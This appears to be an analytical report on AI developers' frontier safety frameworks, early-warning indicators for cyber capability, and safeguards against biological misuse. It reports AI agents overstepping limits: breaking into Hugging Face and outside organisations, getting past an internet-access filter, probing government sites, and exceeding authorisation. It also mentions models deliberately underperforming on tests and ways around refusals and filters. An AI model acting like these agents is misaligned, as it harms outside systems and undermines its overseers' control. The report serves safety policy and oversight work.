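In 2024, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, graded models from low to critical in four areas and barred the release of any model still rated above medium after safeguards. A 2025 revision kept only the High level, which requires safeguards before release, and the Critical level, which also requires them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's clause therefore loosens a default rule, while Anthropic's clauses create a duty to delay only when rivals are behind or behaving well. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

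Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels", but Karnofsky noted that the 2024 version did not specify which protections each level required. DeepMind would choose them case by case. If a model reached a warning score before the protections were ready, DeepMind would either pause further work or add other measures, such as more precise tests. That gave it more freedom than Anthropic or OpenAI had under their policies at the time.

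Developers also differ in which dangers their policies cover. Anthropic's latest policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI treats cyber capability as one of its main categories and put a model at its Critical level in September. Under an earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic already had a list of worrying capabilities for which it had not yet decided a threshold or safeguards.

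Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also differs in its baseline, which is a world that has only the best models of 2023, so small increases from successive models are counted together. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that most developers instead ask how much a new model adds to what people could already do with existing models, and warns that danger can grow without any single model seeming to add much. Suppose a developer accepts any model that raises attackers' success rate by no more than a fifth over the best model already available. After six such models the success rate could have tripled (1.2⁶ ≈ 3) without any of them exceeding the limit.

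The same study found that developers often leave unclear whether they are judging the model alone or the model as used by a particular attacker. A tool that is useless to a novice may save an expert months of work. Two companies could therefore test the same model, describe its level with the same word, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

### What stopped work in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

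OpenAI's first pause in August followed a written threshold. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical cyber level, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced it had stopped, for two weeks, the kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this general type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

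In September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

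Most of these decisions followed models' actions, but the thresholds mainly describe their capabilities. A model can be able to break into a company's computers without ever trying to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been told to do so. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to covering such behaviour. If a model crosses it, the company expects to have a strong argument that the model won't cause irreversible harm, but it lists no incident that would oblige it to stop work.

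Incidents are poor signposts for the worst dangers, because the first serious one may be the catastrophe itself. But the incidents that led companies to pause training in 2026 did limited damage and moved managers to act quickly. Developers could write such incidents into their policies in advance as triggers. For example, if any agent gained unauthorised access to an outside system, the developer would halt similar training until engineers had found the cause. The companies largely did this anyway, but they chose the length and scope of each pause themselves, after the event.

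The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, paused some general releases, and will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this latest delay did not follow an incident. It did not follow from the threshold decision of 10 November either. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its listing documents on 26 October, and had said the reason was to protect the weights from theft.

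In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, since it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would postpone great benefits. He wants legislation to set speed limits for the whole industry. Tech Trenches reports that the proposed legal wait would be 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level once AI systems are improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, and the wait does not apply to researchers working on safety. With the 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, the total would be about 18 months.

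Outsiders will have trouble confirming even the six weeks. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

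## Early warning of dangerous cyber capability

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed a written threshold for cyber capability, a model's ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. Cyber capability is a good area for checking whether warnings come early enough, because testers can rehearse an attack safely, which they can't do with a biological one. They can build an imitation company network, have a model attack it and measure how far it gets. They did this many times in 2025 and 2026, while the models went from completing parts of an attack to completing whole ones.

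### What makes a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the dangerous capability arrives. Like a signpost on the Thames, it has to meet the lead-time condition and be reliable, which here means missing few dangerous models and rarely flagging harmless ones. Planners also have to check it often, because checking every six months can lose them almost six months of warning.

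Cheap tests rarely do all of this. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky starts from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Because limit evals are slow and expensive, he suggests easier tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. Like the simple question sets of 2024, these easier tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes.

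Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and an easy test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. A model that the test doesn't flag has a less than 1% chance of being dangerous, but a flagged model still has only a 26% chance. Such a test becomes much less useful once it flags most models.

For cyberattacks, testers mostly watch three kinds of indicator:

- Precursor skills are the separate abilities that an attack requires, such as finding a flaw in a program.
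- A trend on a scale follows one number, such as the length of task a model can complete, which testers can project forward.
- Partial success on the full task is how much of a complete attack a model manages.

Precursor skills usually improve first, but a model may have them without being able to combine them. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

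### The buffers in developers' policies

Anthropic dropped its warning buffer, a sixfold margin, in 2024, and its latest policy has no cyber threshold to which a new buffer could apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, wrote in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Evidently, a company can identify a risk in its framework without specifying when it will act on it. The Forum acknowledged that thresholds for cyber risk are hard to set and evaluate.

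Google DeepMind has kept its buffer in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which gives the company's Critical Capability Levels "alert thresholds" that draw on test results and expert judgement. It sets these thresholds so that a model should trigger an alert before any successor could reach the critical level between two full assessments. After an alert, the company estimates how far the model is from the critical level and draws up a response.

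DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer, much as flood planners need an earlier trigger when the sea rises faster. But it may also update the threshold after an alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Outsiders have little means of telling whether an adjustment is sensible or just convenient for DeepMind. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

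Gemini 3.1 Pro has already reached the cyber alert threshold, but not the critical level, according to an archived copy of Google's disclosures in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Unless Google moves the threshold, every model at least as capable will set off the same alert, so further alerts will provide no new information. The April version also introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch significant risks earlier, but not yet for cyber.

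### A trend in task length

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on a set of short hacking problems. In May 2026 it reported the models' time horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, here 80%. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

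In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months. If a government acts when models can handle tasks of length *h*₁, and the danger begins at length *h*₂, then

warning = doubling time × log₂(*h*₂ ÷ *h*₁).

Suppose the government acts when the horizon reaches one hour and expects the danger at eight hours. The horizon has to double three times, which takes 24 months if it doubles every 8 months and about 14 if it doubles every 4.7. The government's expected warning would have shrunk by ten months in the three months between the two estimates.

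The February estimate looked solid because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's separate measurements of software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed far above the trend. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to measure the jump in capability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. A planner projecting that trend forward would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, but Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

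### From half an attack to a whole one

AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A model that already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group these steps into nine milestones and let a model use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes.

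Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of the attack in The Last Ones. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial site, in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later recorded 3 of 10.

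Although the average was only 16 steps out of 32, little further improvement was needed to finish. If a model had the same chance *p* of getting through each step, it would finish with probability *p*³². With a 90% chance per step it would finish about 3% of the time, with 96.3% it would finish 30% of the time, and with 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. This is only a rough picture, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but it suggests why steady improvement on individual steps can lead to sudden success on the whole task, with little warning. Someone who learned of Opus 4.6's result on 1 February would have had 65 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

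The network is also easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it was already inside.

### OpenAI's two ratings

Professional hackers practise on capture-the-flag puzzles, breaking into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models solved 27% of its set of these puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November. On 10 December the company announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level of its safety framework.

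On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capability for the first time. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three skills that past attacks with severe harm had all required: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or avoid detection. OpenAI tested each skill against a "canary threshold" and regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High.

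GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag puzzles, and only slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90% against 87%). The big change was on the simulated networks, where it succeeded on 12 of 15 and its predecessor on 8. The scoring there was lenient, because OpenAI counted a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance per try would pass a given network about 81% of the time.

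OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule it out. Like Anthropic's decision on weapons the year before, this was an early response to uncertain evidence.

A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Experts had watched the model break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath.

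| Sign | Date | What followed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts planning for High | 10 December 2025 | High rating, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| Opus 4.6 averages 16 of 32 steps | February 2026 | Mythos Preview, which finishes the attack, announced 7 April | At most 65 days |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 5 February 2026 | Critical rating, 1 September | 208 days |
| Mythos Preview finishes the attack | April 2026 | Critical rating, 1 September | At most 147 days |
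| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | 7 August 2026 | Critical rating, 1 September | 25 days |

The warning was a little shorter than 208 days, because Astra had these abilities before OpenAI confirmed them. The company already suspected them on 7 August, 183 days after the High rating.

### Whether the safeguards were ready

OpenAI had its safeguards for High in place when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and called them the product of an intensive, months-long effort. Some of that work began before 10 December, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2-Codex to refuse harmful requests in much the same way. The 57 days between 10 December and the release would hardly have been enough for all of it.

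OpenAI had nearly seven months before Astra's release and used them to strengthen its filters with each new model. In tests of ways around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and planned to limit its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. The response was therefore working by the time users outside the company got the model, though OpenAI had delayed parts of the release to achieve this.

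OpenAI made only partial use of the warning. Until the summer it mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It cut risky work off from the internet, isolated the environments in which models run code, and extended the monitoring. If the monitors now flag a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

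OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, less than two months after the break-in, so the essential work took less than a third of the 208 days. The company may have moved faster in an emergency than it would have in February, however. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards it already applied to customers would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* helps explain the gap. It requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, but by the time a company can rate a model Critical, it has already been developing it. If the company waits for the rating, some of the protection will come late. A warning score below Critical would have helped, but the August and September announcements describe canary thresholds only for High.

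Acting early would have required extra computing power and delayed research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and some research was still on hold in September. A company that took these measures in February against a danger that arrived in August would have kept them up for six months, during which its managers might have concluded that the alarm was false.

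### How the readings failed

AISI's short suite has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models well. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep the measurements comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on the simulated network. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped results still show the trend, but they understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

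METR's tests reached a similar limit in May. It estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, was at least 16 hours, and warned that its existing tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. If a government had chosen a 30-hour horizon as its trigger, METR could not have reliably told it when a model reached that point. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing. OpenAI then had to build a new version from more recent flaws, partly because it worried that the model had seen the public ones in training.

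Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that testers now need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These harder tests are more complicated to set up, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI is also adding defences to its simulated networks, which will make them more realistic, but new scores will not be comparable with earlier ones.

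Testing also lagged behind the models. The Mythos Preview that AISI reported on in April was an earlier version than the one it tested in May. The earlier version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. Those scores are not far apart statistically, since a model with a constant 45% chance of success would score three or lower about a quarter of the time, and six or higher about as often. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. Epoch AI traces much of the spring's argument over whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5 to people comparing scores from the early version, or from tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Planners who relied on those early scores would have underestimated a model that Anthropic's partners were already using.

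A model can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, in which case its score gives no warning.

### Which signs came early, and which led to nothing

Precursor skills appeared first. In February, Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of the single-skill network attacks in its tests and 72% of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 59% on those scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The February scores showed that the model mainly lacked the ability to chain the skills together, but not how quickly later models would learn to do it.

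That indicator is easy to choose in hindsight. Irregular also tested whether models could evade detection, which any serious attacker needs to do. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53%, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% and Astra 52%. A planner who had reasonably picked evasion as the signpost would have seen almost no change while OpenAI's rating went from High to Critical.

Other warnings, including Google's alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, came without the danger following, or at least nobody could tell whether it had. OpenAI's December warning was premature for its next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which was too inconsistent to reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex may never have been High either, and no known catastrophe followed its release. But it was released with safeguards, and if these worked, the result would look the same as a false alarm.

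Public records of software flaws are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise may partly reflect spending on the search. When the maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

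Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators at once, reading them often and looking for sudden jumps as well as trends. The jump in April supports the last recommendation. But following several indicators helps only if planners decide in advance how to combine them. Suppose each of three independent tests catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Acting on a single flag catches 99.9% of the dangerous models but also stops 49% of the harmless ones. Waiting for all three, as OpenAI did with its canaries, stops fewer than 1% of the harmless models but misses 27% of the dangerous ones. In practice the tests are not independent, which narrows the difference between the two rules. Two threshold crossings at one company are too few to estimate the real error rates.

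People who defend ordinary networks can treat the leading developers' models as an early warning, because similar abilities later appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on AISI's short tasks. That gave defenders about four months' warning, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. AISI cautions that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do so as quickly, a hospital or water company will have about four months after each jump to fix its systems.

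## When safeguards against biological misuse stop being enough

A water company can repair its software within months of learning that attackers have a new tool, but nobody can protect a whole population from a new pathogen that quickly. AI developers therefore concentrate on keeping dangerous biological help from people who would misuse it. They filter conversations, vet users, monitor accounts, guard model weights and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Like the Thames walls, each of these measures has an adaptation tipping point, which here is the level of model ability above which the help that still gets through does too much harm.

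### Calculating the limit

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that the safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten attempts get through. Suppose also that society will tolerate 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. The safeguards are then adequate as long as the model adds less than 0.1 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success, because 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. In general,

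limit on the added chance = tolerated extra successes ÷ (attempts × share that gets through).

If the developer makes the safeguards ten times better, only one attempt gets through and the limit on the added chance rises to 1 percentage point. If the added chance doubles every 4 months, the safeguards stay sufficient for about 4 × log₂10 ≈ 13 months longer.

| Share that gets through | Attempts that get through | Limit on the added chance | Time gained |
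|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 points | None |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 point | 13 months |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10 points | 27 months |

The developer needs another tenfold improvement every 13 months. If the added chance doubles every two months instead, each improvement lasts half as long.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows most of the real ones. The number of attempts is especially uncertain. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic notes that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties. With 10 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the limit would be 10 percentage points and the tipping point would come 27 months later. The doubling time of 4 months comes from tests of hacking and software skills, and may not hold for biology. The tolerated risk is a political choice, which Anthropic expresses in words, calling its models'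 contribution to catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible".

The formula also counts successful attacks, not deaths. If a new kind of weapon would kill ten times as many people as a known one, society would presumably tolerate a tenth as many successful attacks, and the limit would fall tenfold.

Testers can at least study the other two inputs, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. Both depend on who the attacker is.

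### What each safeguard assumes about the attacker

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon. Karnofsky drew a similar line in 2024 between advising a non-expert and strengthening a state's weapons programme.

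A developer that relies on refusals assumes that attackers give up when the model refuses. But people have published many effective ways around refusals, and Anthropic says they work on most current models unless a filter backs up the refusals. Refusals are therefore enough only while the model can give a novice little help, which means below CB-1.

Anthropic's decisions in 2025 roughly followed this rule. The company gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 with its baseline protections, largely refusals and usage rules, and added filters to Opus 4. It added them even though the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, slightly below the 2.8 mark Anthropic had set,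 and every participant who used Opus 4 still hit a critical failure.

Misuse filters are separate AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a way around the filters that works only briefly, or that makes the answers worse, would not help much. A more capable model could weaken this assumption by giving a complete plan in one session. Anthropic admits that it can't say with confidence whether a novice could carry out such a plan without further help. If a novice could, the share of attempts that gets through would rise as models improved, even if the filters stayed the same.

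Better models can also help people find ways around filters. Anthropic reported that a system it finished in October to find weaknesses in its filters matched or beat the best human attempts against the biology filters, in days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to repair its filters first, but attackers may eventually have something similar.

Near CB-2, the filters have to classify requests that look like ordinary science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as legitimate research. A filter that stops them will also stop some legitimate researchers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with filters that pass advanced biology requests to a weaker model. It acknowledged putting broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

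Some scientists need the answers that filters block, so developers exempt them after checking who they are. Developers assume that these people have good intentions and keep their accounts secure. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and exempted a few hundred other users. It also serves models without these filters to people with US security clearances on isolated government networks.

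Suppose one exempt user a year attempts an attack. In the invented example, 11 attempts would then get through instead of 10. Making the filters ten times better would cut that number to 2. This is a 5.5-fold improvement, which gains about 10 months instead of 13. The exemptions make up a growing share of the risk as the filters improve.

A qualified biologist gains relatively little from a model at CB-1, because she already has most of the skills it gives a novice, but she may gain the most from a model at CB-2. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that people with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Vetting therefore has to become stricter as models approach CB-2.

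A developer that relies on account monitoring assumes that an attacker will use the same account for long enough to attract attention, and can't easily get another. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful filters over past conversations to find misuse it had missed. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results did not lead to enough useful action. It still investigates accounts, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses.

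Monitoring fails once a model can give attackers what they need before anyone notices and acts. If staff take a month to detect misuse and close the account, the safeguard fails when a model cuts the time an attacker needs its help from three months to two weeks.

Someone who steals the model weights can undo the refusal training, as Karnofsky explained in his Carnegie Endowment essay on if-then commitments. They also escape the filters, vetting and monitoring, because these run on the developer's computers. The February report excluded state-backed attackers from its security claims, as well as the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic had already left out of its standard in 2025.

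That exclusion matters much more at CB-2 than it did at CB-1. Many states can hire people who understand known weapons, but a CB-2 model would help well-funded teams such as state programmes. In June, Anthropic said that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. Anthropic did not think that states were prioritising such attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market, but weight security is still the safeguard with the smallest remaining margin.

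### What the trials have measured

How much AI raises an attacker's chance of success is the hardest input to measure. The closest substitute for a real attack is still Active Site's trial, in which 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of novices with only the internet completed the three main tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the full results.

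The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). At the top of that interval, AI would have raised the chance of success from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of nearly 11 percentage points is about a hundred times the limit in the invented example. The trial therefore couldn't exclude a large effect, although it found no evidence of one.

A larger trial would not solve this, because at the trial's success rates, researchers would need about a million people in each group to reliably detect an increase of 0.1 percentage points. A trial can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is below a limit this strict.

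The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group still did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than their planned result.

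The trial's models had no misuse filters, but newer ones know more, and users may get more help from them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let people do the tasks separately, while a real attacker would have to find the equipment and carry out the whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

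AI's effect looks much larger when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a set of long virology tasks, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The difference between this study and Active Site's suggests that laboratory skill still limits novices even when they have good advice.

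Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Active Site's result doesn't refute this, because its paid participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions and an attacker might persist for a year. But a model's good instructions may still do little to help someone who can't follow them.

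### Anthropic's judgements near CB-2

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, though it says it can't be fully confident that the model passes that threshold. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but was "near the border", and that the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in designing a defence against an engineered crop disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the generalist teams had outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

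Six teams are too few for much confidence. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. That also depends on how large the advantage would have been without AI, and the published account doesn't describe any teams that worked without it.

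In a separate trial, however, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Testers found that the model was weak at producing new ideas and tended to go along with bad ones. It sometimes carried out plans despite having already identified flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would have worked.

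The wording of the threshold also affected the decision. Version 3.3 of the policy changed the CB-2 threshold from helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to replacing world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording, because Anthropic judged that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of developing a new weapon.

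Without waiting for the threshold, Anthropic added the new biology filters to Fable 5 and began a programme of vetted access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. The sign came early enough for these two measures, but it may not have for weight security, because Anthropic was still developing its protection against states when it released the model.

In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and it later decided that Mythos 5.1 was not CB-2 either. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, and the review found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the decision. The reviewers also suspect that the model had too little computing power in one test to show its full ability. If they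 are right, the evidence that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 is weaker than it looks.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards stop people from using that ability. Anthropic has had to rely on the second argument since it put Opus 4 behind filters.

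Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer hires skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they spend evading the safeguards. Its experts then estimate how much of that time a real attacker would be willing to spend. The yearly risk is

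*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers vary in the time they will invest. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and without any model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

In this calculation, safeguards work by making an attack take longer. An attacker who needs answers to 300 requests and sends five a day takes 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds 140 days, the attack takes 200. If 50% of attackers would persist for 60 days but only 5% for 200, the safeguards cut the number of successful attacks by 90%.

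Suppose a better model needs only 30 requests to give the same help, and evading the safeguards takes as long per request as before. An attacker then needs 20 days in total, and nearly every attacker will spend that long. The safeguards have lost most of their value although nobody has found a new way around them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

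They also simulate what happens if someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit and the developer has promised to respond within one month, which meets the lead-time condition with two months to spare. But the three months depend on their example settings, and they call the one month arbitrary. If the model shortened an attacker's project enough for the risk to exceed the limit within three weeks, a response that took a month would come too late.

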